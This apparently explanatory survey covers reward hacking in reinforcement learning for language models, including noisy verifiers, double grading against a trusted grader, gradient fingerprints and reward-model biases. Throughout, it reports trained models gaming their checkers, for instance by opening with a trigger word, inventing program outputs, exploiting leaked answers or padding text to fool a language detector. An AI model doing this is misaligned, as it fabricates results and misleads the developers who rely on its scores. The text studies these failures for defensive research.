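Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked exactly, so they could add chosen errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. With clean rewards, accuracy rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent. Accepting a random 20 or 50 percent of wrong answers, or rejecting the same share of right ones, mostly just delayed learning.

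When the verifier systematically rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and caught up. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its replies with repeated English words, which made the language-detection software misidentify the language.

Systematic acceptance of wrong answers had worse effects. In one setting, the verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy levelled off well below its clean value, as in the example of verifier B. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on one side only, for instance only answers that were too high. This lowered the initial error rate, but the verifier now rewarded a consistent bias, and the outcome was worse.

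In another setting, the verifier accepted any output that contained a particular word. If the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and otherwise did mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. If the word was "python", they learned to write a program and then invent its result, because they couldn't run it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy ended at 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", against 85.6 percent with a clean verifier.

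To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average ground-truth advantage of the outputs that contain it. The conditional advantage times the trigger's frequency is the covariance between using the trigger and being right, apart from GRPO's scaling. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, and the results fit the covariance. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before doing harm.

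Using the exact checker on one step in ten largely rescued the runs that would have levelled off, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Verifiers that nobody has sabotaged can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model acting as judge gave credit for stock openings, after which 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty answers. But in a third study, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points and changed accuracy on new problems by no more than 0.2. The tests' errors repeated, but the policy did not learn to exploit them further over 800 steps, apparently because they contained nothing it could use.

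### Results against the claim that noise is mild

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that bad labels harm training. Earlier work had trained models on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong and found little loss of accuracy. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such set and found that at least 16 percent of its "wrong" answers were right. Trained on the remaining wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

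They found similar losses with ordinary human errors. Of 600 questions sampled from a dataset used to train models to write database queries, 62 percent needed correction. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate when trained on the original versions than when trained on the corrected ones.

The errors in these keys are repeatable, however, because a key contains the same wrong answer each time a question returns. In the mathematics experiment, the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them. It earned a 149 percent higher average reward with the wrong key than with the right one. A correction designed for random flips did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Their results are therefore evidence that distortion does harm and do not contradict the experiments with random flips.

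The flip-rate formula doesn't account for all of these results. A key with no right answers has c = 1, so 1 − a − c is negative and accuracy should fall. Accuracy did fall below the untrained model's when the key consisted of random numbers, but it rose somewhat when the key consisted of the model's own mistakes, presumably because the rewarded outputs still taught the model the right format.

Other results do count against the claim. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated random flips poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at a flip rate of 30 percent. They also report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model. Those runs had a KL penalty, a fixed length and no *clipping*, a common limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. Restoring clipping in a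 short test recovered about 6 points.

The choice of model may also make noise look milder than it is. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even rewards unrelated to the quality of the answer could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points or more. Gupta and Joshi report that purely random rewards added 21.4 points and correct ones 29.1, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. This may be partly because Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of a problem, it could complete the text for more than half of MATH-500, compared with 4 percent for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

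### Heavy-tailed errors

The small-step calculation assumes that a small KL divergence means a small change in every output's probability. Kwa and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. They treat the proxy reward as value plus an error, and consider errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the starting policy, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If a new policy produces them 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. By producing larger errors less often, a policy can reach any average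 proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its ordinary outputs are no better than before.

If the error exceeded x with probability e^−x, a policy of this kind would need a divergence of about 15 for the same gain, however far into the tail it went. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises average value without limit. The correlation ρ does not determine whether the error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. In the heavy-tailed example, the error has a variance of only 0.75, so ρ² could be close to 1.

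This proves that such policies exist, but training might never find them. An ordinary run would need about a billion samples to produce one of the outputs in the example. Shang and colleagues, who sort reward errors by their effect on training, later proved that when rewards lie between −1 and 1, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect a training run of limited length. Rewards within those bounds cannot have heavy tails, so the result does not show what would happen if the policy came across a rare but enormous reward.

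Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They then searched for texts that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these texts 1 percent of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The researchers caution that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of value, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

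They suggest bounded rewards as one remedy, but a right/wrong verifier's rewards are already bounded. A bound only prevents a few enormous scores from dominating the average. The verifier that accepted "python" never gave a reward above 1, and accuracy still fell almost to zero.

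## Estimating gradient alignment by grading the same outputs twice

A developer can estimate gradient alignment by scoring a sample of the policy's outputs twice, once with the reward model and once with a more trusted grader, such as a human expert or a much stronger model. If both graders tend to give the same outputs higher scores, a small training step should raise the ground-truth reward. The trusted grader is too slow or expensive to score every output in training but may be able to score a thousand.

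The reward model's own scores are not enough to estimate gradient alignment, however many there are. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a verifier that accepts every right answer and perhaps some wrong ones. Two cases can have the same model, prompts and verifier, but differ in whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Training produces the same kinds of outputs, rewards and gradients in both, so no method that relies on these alone can tell the cases apart.

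Checking some of the accepted answers can be enough to correct the training. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the updates to make the wrong ones less likely, accuracy reached 95.2 percent. Auditing was easy in this test because they had already taught the model to copy hints, so a small sample contained plenty of errors.

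### From two sets of scores to one number

The developer samples several outputs for each prompt from the current policy and scores each output with both graders. Subtracting each grader's average on that prompt gives two sets of advantages, and Ye and Benton's measure is the average correlation between them:

alignment = average over prompts of E[A_proxy A_true] / (σ_proxy σ_true)

Here σ_proxy and σ_true are the standard deviations of the two graders' scores on the prompt. The outputs have to come from the current policy, because training will reinforce those outputs.

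Suppose the policy writes four outputs for a prompt. The trusted grader scores them 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the reward model scores them 7, 8, 3 and 2. Both averages are 5, so the advantages are 3, 1, −1 and −3 for the trusted grader and 2, 3, −2 and −3 for the reward model. Multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 6 + 3 + 2 + 9 = 20. The squared advantages add up to 20 and 26, so the correlation is 20/√(20 × 26), or 0.88. The reward model puts the two best outputs in the wrong order, but training on its scores would still move probability from bad outputs to good ones.

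On a second prompt, the trusted scores are again 8, 6, 4 and 2, but the reward model gives 2, 3, 8 and 7. The correlation is −0.88, so training would make the worse outputs more common. The reward model is useful on the first prompt and harmful on the second, but the average correlation is zero, which makes it look uninformative. A developer who looked at the prompts separately could leave the second one out of training.

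The average can also hide a benefit, because it gives every prompt the same weight. Suppose the outputs for the second prompt are almost equally good, with trusted scores of 5.3, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.7. The correlation there is still −0.88, but the change in ground-truth reward depends on the covariance, which is 5 on the first prompt and only −0.5 on the second. Training on both would therefore increase ground-truth reward, so the covariance is worth reporting too.

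### Why the scores need centring

A prompt's difficulty affects both graders' scores. Suppose the trusted grader gives two outputs for an easy prompt 9 and 8, and two for a hard prompt 3 and 2. The reward model gives the first pair 8 and 9, and the second pair 2 and 3. Across all four outputs the correlation is 0.95, but within each prompt it is −1. Training compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, so every step would favor the output the trusted grader scored lower. The regional manager example had the same problem, because the local economy moved sales and profit together.

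*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. Choosing GPT-5's highest-scored answer to each prompt captured 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

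GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. In training, tied outputs have the same advantage, so the update cannot favour the better one. If all the outputs for a prompt tie, the correlation is undefined, and a developer has to decide whether to drop the prompt or count it as zero. In a separate test, Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two answers was better instead of asking for two scores, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. These results are about choosing between finished answers, not about training.

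### How many outputs are enough

Ye and Benton estimate that measuring the average correlation cleanly takes on the order of a thousand outputs. By a rough calculation, with 16 outputs for a prompt and two unrelated graders, the correlation on that prompt has a standard error of about 0.26. Averaging over 50 prompts, which takes 800 outputs, reduces the error to about 0.04. If the true correlation also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error of the average is about 0.06.

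Spreading the 800 outputs over 200 prompts would make the average slightly more precise, but the results for single prompts would be almost useless. With only four outputs per prompt and normally distributed scores, two graders whose scores were unrelated would show a correlation of −0.88 or lower on about 6 percent of prompts by chance. A developer who wants to find the prompts where training does harm therefore needs many outputs per prompt.

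### Using the actual gradients

A developer with access to the model's parameters can instead estimate ∇J_true·Δθ directly. In the method Ye and Benton describe, the developer replaces the proxy scores with the trusted scores in the usual policy gradient formula, then takes the dot product of the result with the parameter change that a training step actually made.

Unlike double grading, this calculation accounts for the parameters outputs share. Suppose the reward model rightly scores confident replies higher on one prompt and gives every reply to a second prompt the same score. The second prompt then contributes nothing to the update, but the update from the first may make confident replies more common on both, and confident replies to the second may be wrong. Double grading doesn't measure this effect, but it requires only the outputs and their scores, and a developer can use it to compare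 reward models before any training.

The extra information did not make the gradient-based estimate reliable in Ye and Benton's experiments. Estimates of this kind usually predicted that the trusted score would rise, even when it was falling. At one point in a run where the score dropped sharply, the gradient-based estimate did predict a fall, but a much smaller one. This may be because policies improve gradually but can get worse suddenly, for example when they start to produce incoherent or overlong text. An estimate based on the slope at the current parameters cannot predict such a sudden change.

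Trusted examples can replace a trusted grader. Before reinforcement learning, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model for a few steps on clean data and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The task was mathematics, with prompts that leaked the answers. Under ordinary training, the average reward on prompts without the leak peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. When updates were restricted to five directions, the average reward at the end of the second pass was 0.53. The method restricts updates without estimating how well they are aligned, and it blocks any useful learning in other directions. The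 evidence so far is a preliminary study of one model on one task.

### Training with a stand-in for an expert

Ye and Benton used double grading to train models for work that only an expert can judge well. They had Qwen3-8B write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 plan the first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment research. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the expert. The expert critiqued each output and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was a copy of the model being trained, prompted or fine-tuned to grade like the expert.

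Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 gradings and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton call this increase the performance gap and report how much of it each proxy recovered.

| How they made the proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Wrote a rubric from the expert's feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
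| Showed it examples of the expert's grading on each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuned it on the expert's critiques and scores | about 80% to 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned it on what it could learn from the critiques alone | about 80% | not reported |

For the stories, the rubrics required about a fiftieth as many expert gradings as direct training. For the plans, they required about a thirtieth as many but did no better than the plain grading instructions. Fine-tuning recovered about 80 percent of the gap on stories with as little as a twentieth of the gradings, and all of it with a third. On plans, it recovered the whole gap with a tenth.

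Double grading helped to choose the rubrics. For the stories, Ye and Benton produced 20 candidates at a time, measured each one's correlation with the expert on 800 validation outputs (16 for each of 50 prompts), and used the average score from the best three. For the plans, they chose among 10 candidates using 960 outputs (16 for each of 60 prompts). Candidates' correlations varied by about 0.1 in either direction, a difference that samples of this size can just about detect. Testing more candidates takes no more expert time, since the same expert scores serve for all of them. But the best candidate's measured correlation will tend to be too high, because it was chosen partly through luck on those outputs. Choosing between proxies and checking for over-optimisation together used most of the expert gradings in the prompting experiments.

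The researchers also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone. It had as much data as the fine-tuned proxy that recovered the whole gap on stories, but in every round the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Fresh scores restored its correlation with the expert each time, but only briefly. This suggests that the expert's reasons matter more than the scores. However, the scores-only model also graded without first writing a critique, so part of the difference may come from reasoning before grading rather than from the richer training data.

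### What the correlation predicts

Among proxies made in the same way, those with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies. Correlation was less useful for comparing different kinds of proxy. Some prompts with a few example gradings had high correlations, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics.

Fine-tuned proxies from different rounds also had similar correlations on outputs from near the start of training. When Ye and Benton retrained the story-writing model from scratch with each proxy, those from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap. The first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. The proxies' correlations differed clearly only after several hundred steps, when the policy was writing a different kind of story.

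The correlation generally fell during training, and it fell faster when the proxy was easier to over-optimise. Sometimes the expert's score dropped while the correlation was still positive, so a positive correlation is not enough to show that it is safe to continue. In their prompting experiments, Ye and Benton also had the expert score about 100 fresh outputs at regular intervals to see whether quality had fallen.

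These findings come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Runs that differed only in their random seed began to over-optimise at quite different times. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found similar variation across 325 runs in which small models could cheat on programming problems. A model that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of outputs per prompt, and it varied between runs with identical settings. *SimHack* measured how often models cheated, not correlations between graders, but its results are another reason not to treat one measurement at the start as a forecast.

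### When the trusted grader makes the same mistakes

The trusted grader's own errors can make the estimate too low or too high, depending on whether the reward model makes the same ones.

Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of an output's true value, a bias toward long answers and some other error, all independent and with equal variance. The score's correlation with true value is then 1/√3, or 0.58, which is what a perfect trusted grader would measure. If the trusted grader's scores also contained random noise of the same variance, the measured correlation would be 0.41. If they contained the reward model's length bias instead of the noise, it would be 0.82. As with the supervisor's ratings, averaging would remove the noise but not the bias.

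When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times in the story experiment, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. This ordinary noise would have made the measured correlations somewhat too low.

Shared errors are harder to detect, and language models have many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that pass wrong answers because they would have given the same answers. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. A stronger grader may not solve the problem, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges' errors stayed correlated even when each company's higher-tier model did the judging.

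Adding graders helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated that a different panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5, and found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. So a grader from another company, such as the one *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used to check the training judge every 20 steps, is a sensible but probably incomplete precaution.

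In Ye and Benton's experiment on research plans, the policy, the proxy and the expert were all Claude models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges favour answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Centring would have removed a bonus that the expert added equally to every plan, but the preference was closely associated with how predictable the judge found the text, which can differ between two plans by the same model. If the proxy and the expert both preferred predictable plans, the measured correlation would be too high.

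The graders can also share a mistake because they follow the same instructions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a rubric. Using the rubric, a panel of three leading models from different companies rated the trained model above the original on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel rated the original higher on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and little went to errors it should avoid.

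A developer who used the panel with the rubric as the trusted grader would therefore have concluded that training was going well. Ye and Benton's simplest proxy had the same grading instructions as the expert, so any omission in them could have affected both.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that even the judges without a rubric may share failures with the verifiers they were checking. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. Double grading could also use such a set, with answers from people or exact checks. If the trusted grader's errors on those examples tend to match the reward model's, the estimated alignment is too high.

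### Grouping responses by their gradients

Gradients can also help find individual responses that exploit a flaw in the reward, with far fewer labels than double grading requires. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute a fingerprint for each response from the parameter change that would make the model more likely to write it. They calculate this change for small sets of added parameters in five layers of the model, compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a standard length, so that only its direction matters.

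An algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and judges whether they cheat. The researchers label the groups from these judgments and score every other response by its distance from the two centres. The fingerprint does not use the reward, and the method does not estimate whether an update would raise the ground-truth reward. Moya and colleagues' proof does not rule out this method, because the 32 judgments add information from outside the training record.

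Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions that models could get right by guessing. To find which responses relied on a leak, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and is high only if a method catches most of the cheating and raises few false alarms.

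On logic and programming, fingerprints scored about 0.8. TRACE, a rival method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether it already has the answer, scored about 0.6. A Qwen2.5 language model that read the responses scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming, though a stronger reader might have done better. On a different collection of open-ended cases, *RH-Detect* (2026) found that a reader ranked a cheating response above an honest one 82 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model.

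The researchers then stopped training before cheating took over, sampled responses with correct answers, discarded those a method flagged, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Accuracy without help from leaks, in percent, was as follows.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the point where they stopped | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
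| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Continued with no filtering | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Trained without the leaks | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

Fingerprints gave the best result of the three selections on every task, but recovered less than half of the difference between the stopping point and training without leaks. The models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

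The judge that labels the groups can be wrong, just like a trusted grader. On programming, it considered nearly all the responses it read from the better group honest, but the test with wrong hints confirmed only 55 to 59 percent of that group as honest. The method only requires the judge to identify the better group, which it still did correctly. A more serious limit is that the algorithm tends to divide responses into groups of similar size. On mathematics, the F1 score fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.16 at step 20, when more than 90 percent of the responses relied on the leak.

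## Comparing the reward model's weight on each quality with the intended weight

A low correlation between a reward model's scores and a trusted grader's shows that the scores differ, but not which qualities of the answers account for the difference. To find out, a developer can list qualities such as accuracy, length, agreement with the user and formatting, estimate how much the reward model's score responds to each, and compare these weights with how much each quality should count. This method comes closest to Baker's comparison of y with d, with qualities in place of tasks.

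### A distortion index for each quality

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the models of Baker and of Holmstrom and Milgrom to reward models. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

In their model, a policy divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities. The intended weight on quality i is w_i, and the reward model's weight is r_i. The reward model measures only K of the qualities, so r_i is zero for the rest. The policy does not follow the reward alone, because it has already absorbed some of what the developer wants. It behaves as if quality i had the effective weight

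λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the policy pursues only the score, and at λ = 0 it pursues only what the developer intends. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by the intended one:

D_i = λ(r_i/w_i) + (1 − λ)

For an unmeasured quality, this is just 1 − λ.

Suppose a reward model measures accuracy and agreeable tone but not whether an answer expresses uncertainty. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality rise with the square root of the effort put into it.

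| Quality | Intended weight | Reward model's weight | Effective weight | Index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 66% | 53% |
| Agreeable tone | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 11% | 42% |
| Admitting doubt | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 24% | 6% |

The policy puts about four times the ideal effort into tone and a quarter of the ideal into admitting doubt, but it still achieves 92 percent of the highest possible value. With square-root returns, this fraction is the cosine of the angle between the effective and intended weights. In the contract, the fraction is the squared cosine because the budget of effort is not fixed, as it is here. If λ were 1, the fraction would fall to 72 percent.

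A developer should compare the indices with one another and not with 1, because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little, which can mislead. If we multiply the reward model's weights in the example by 1.5, the index for accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1.1, yet accuracy's share of effort falls from 53 to 48 percent, because the index for tone rises more and the budget doesn't grow.

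### The procedure

Wang and Huang set out seven steps. The developer lists the qualities that matter for the task, asks experts or users how much each should count, and estimates the reward model's weights. The developer then calculates the index for each quality, ranks the qualities by it, and either monitors the extreme ones or adjusts the reward model. The last step, checking how close the system is to undermining the evaluation itself, is optional because it depends on a conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will start to do this.

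The first three steps are hard. People may disagree about the intended weights, and the right weight can depend on the prompt, since accuracy matters less in a joke than in an answer about dosage. Computing the index also requires λ, which Wang and Huang suggest estimating by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation, though they give no worked example.

One proposal for measuring the reward model's weights is to take derivatives of the score or, if the developer cannot see inside the model, to change the input and observe how the score changes. Derivatives help less than they seem to, because the score is a differentiable function of the numbers that encode the text, and none of those numbers is "accuracy". To measure the weight on accuracy, someone still has to produce a version of the answer that differs only in accuracy.

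The effect of training depends on both the weights and how much each quality varies among the policy's outputs, so even correct weights do not determine it. If the three qualities in the example varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between proxy and true reward would be 0.72, the same as the cosine at λ = 1. The reward model's excessive weight on tone would have no effect on the update if every answer had the same tone.

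### Is distortion inevitable?

The paper's main claim is that reward hacking is a permanent feature of training that developers cannot fix. The proof requires K to be smaller than N, so that the evaluation misses at least one quality that matters, which is plausible for most open-ended tasks. But it shows only that some value is lost, and the loss may be tiny. If the reward model weighted two qualities correctly and missed a third quality that mattered one-fifth as much as either, the policy in the example would achieve 99 percent of the possible value even at λ = 1.

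The model also assumes that the reward model gives every measured quality a positive weight, so unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index. But a reward model that penalizes answers for admitting doubt does worse than one that gives admitting doubt no weight.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows when a system can use tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong together in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, more than a developer can realistically check separately. They reject the idea that a single score for the finished work could reflect all these interactions at once, because such a score covers only one dimension (K = 1), however complex the model that produces it.

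Wang and Huang's own equations show that a single score need not distort a policy's effort. The policy in their model maximises a weighted sum, which is a single number, and K counts the qualities that affect the sum. If the reward model's weights in the example were 5, 2 and 3, or 10, 4 and 6, all three indices would be equal and the policy would divide its effort ideally. Value rises fastest in only one direction, so a score that points the same way has no distortion, even though, as Wang and Huang object, a single score can steer a policy in only one direction.

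A single score discards information. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. The harm there comes from scoring the two equally when the proof is better. Two answers can also deserve the same score, because one is more accurate and the other is clearer, and the score then keeps all the information needed for training. But it doesn't show the developer which quality the reward model has misjudged.

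### Changing one quality at a time

One can estimate the reward model's weight on a quality such as length by having a language model rewrite each answer so that only that quality changes, then comparing the scores of the two versions. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers might not isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be more thorough or better written. A correlation in a company's past figures has the same flaw.

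Rewriting introduces error because language models make changes nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. They have GPT-4o change the quality, then change it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the unwanted changes tend to cancel out.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews, using a quality that should not matter, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, which makes it look as if the reward model deducts two points for an initial vowel. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect from comparing the two rewrites was zero. Across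 all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimates from one rewrite and from simple averages moved further from zero as the typos increased.

The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the quality under study. A rewriter that adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one would break the first condition.

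On several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may be an artefact of simple averaging. One of the models was designed to correct another's biases, including its bias towards length, and had improved less than the simple averages implied.

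### Reward models compared with people

The weights are useful only when compared with a standard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used people's preferences as the standard. They took 100 questions for each of five qualities: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each question, they used double rewriting to produce a plain answer and one with more of the quality. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models. They also tested three general language models, including GPT-4o, as judges.

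On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority's choice in 39.4 percent of cases. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half of the time. A strong preference is not enough to show distortion, though. The models preferred answers with lists in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 percent.

Flattery shows a limit of using people's choices as the standard. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, in about 50 percent of pairs, while the language models used as judges chose them in roughly 75 to 85 percent. But a developer might well want less flattery than people choose, and a reward model that matches people's choices would then give flattery too much weight.

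Part of the distortion may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4 percent of the time. This is a slight preference, and people may have chosen those answers for other reasons, but the reward models seem to have greatly amplified it.

The researchers then tried to fix the reward models by retraining them. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted quality, added that quality to the answer people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the other answer higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to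 44.4 percent for flattery. The reward models had not been scoring lists or flattery too highly compared with people, and training on the new examples lowered the scores for both.

Commercial and academic developers seem to have overcorrected for length in a similar way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), and then with a wordier version of the correct one (about 480 words). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was wordy, so the weight on length had changed from positive to negative.

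All five reward models put too little weight on admitting doubt. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them fell by 22.6 percent on average. Even among wrong answers, where doubt is appropriate, the models scored the confident version higher. This amounts to a negative weight on admitting doubt, which Wang and Huang's model rules out.

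Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these numbers over wordy answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing this component from each new answer's numbers narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers. The same method reduced the penalty on answers that express doubt. Applying all the corrections lowered average accuracy on a general test from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

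The method failed for agreement with the user. On questions the reward models could otherwise get right, they preferred a wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases when the user had suggested it. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. A list of qualities gives agreement one weight, but no single weight can be right because the developer wants agreement only when the user is correct.

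### Qualities that nobody listed

A comparison of weights covers only the qualities on the list, but training can reinforce anything that raises the score. Reducing an excessive weight on a listed quality can make an unlisted one more important, because it increases the relative weight of all the others.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced this effect by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. At the highest penalty, average replies shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. This probably happened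 because hedging takes extra words and reward models already tend to score it lower, so the penalty added to the policy's incentive to leave it out.

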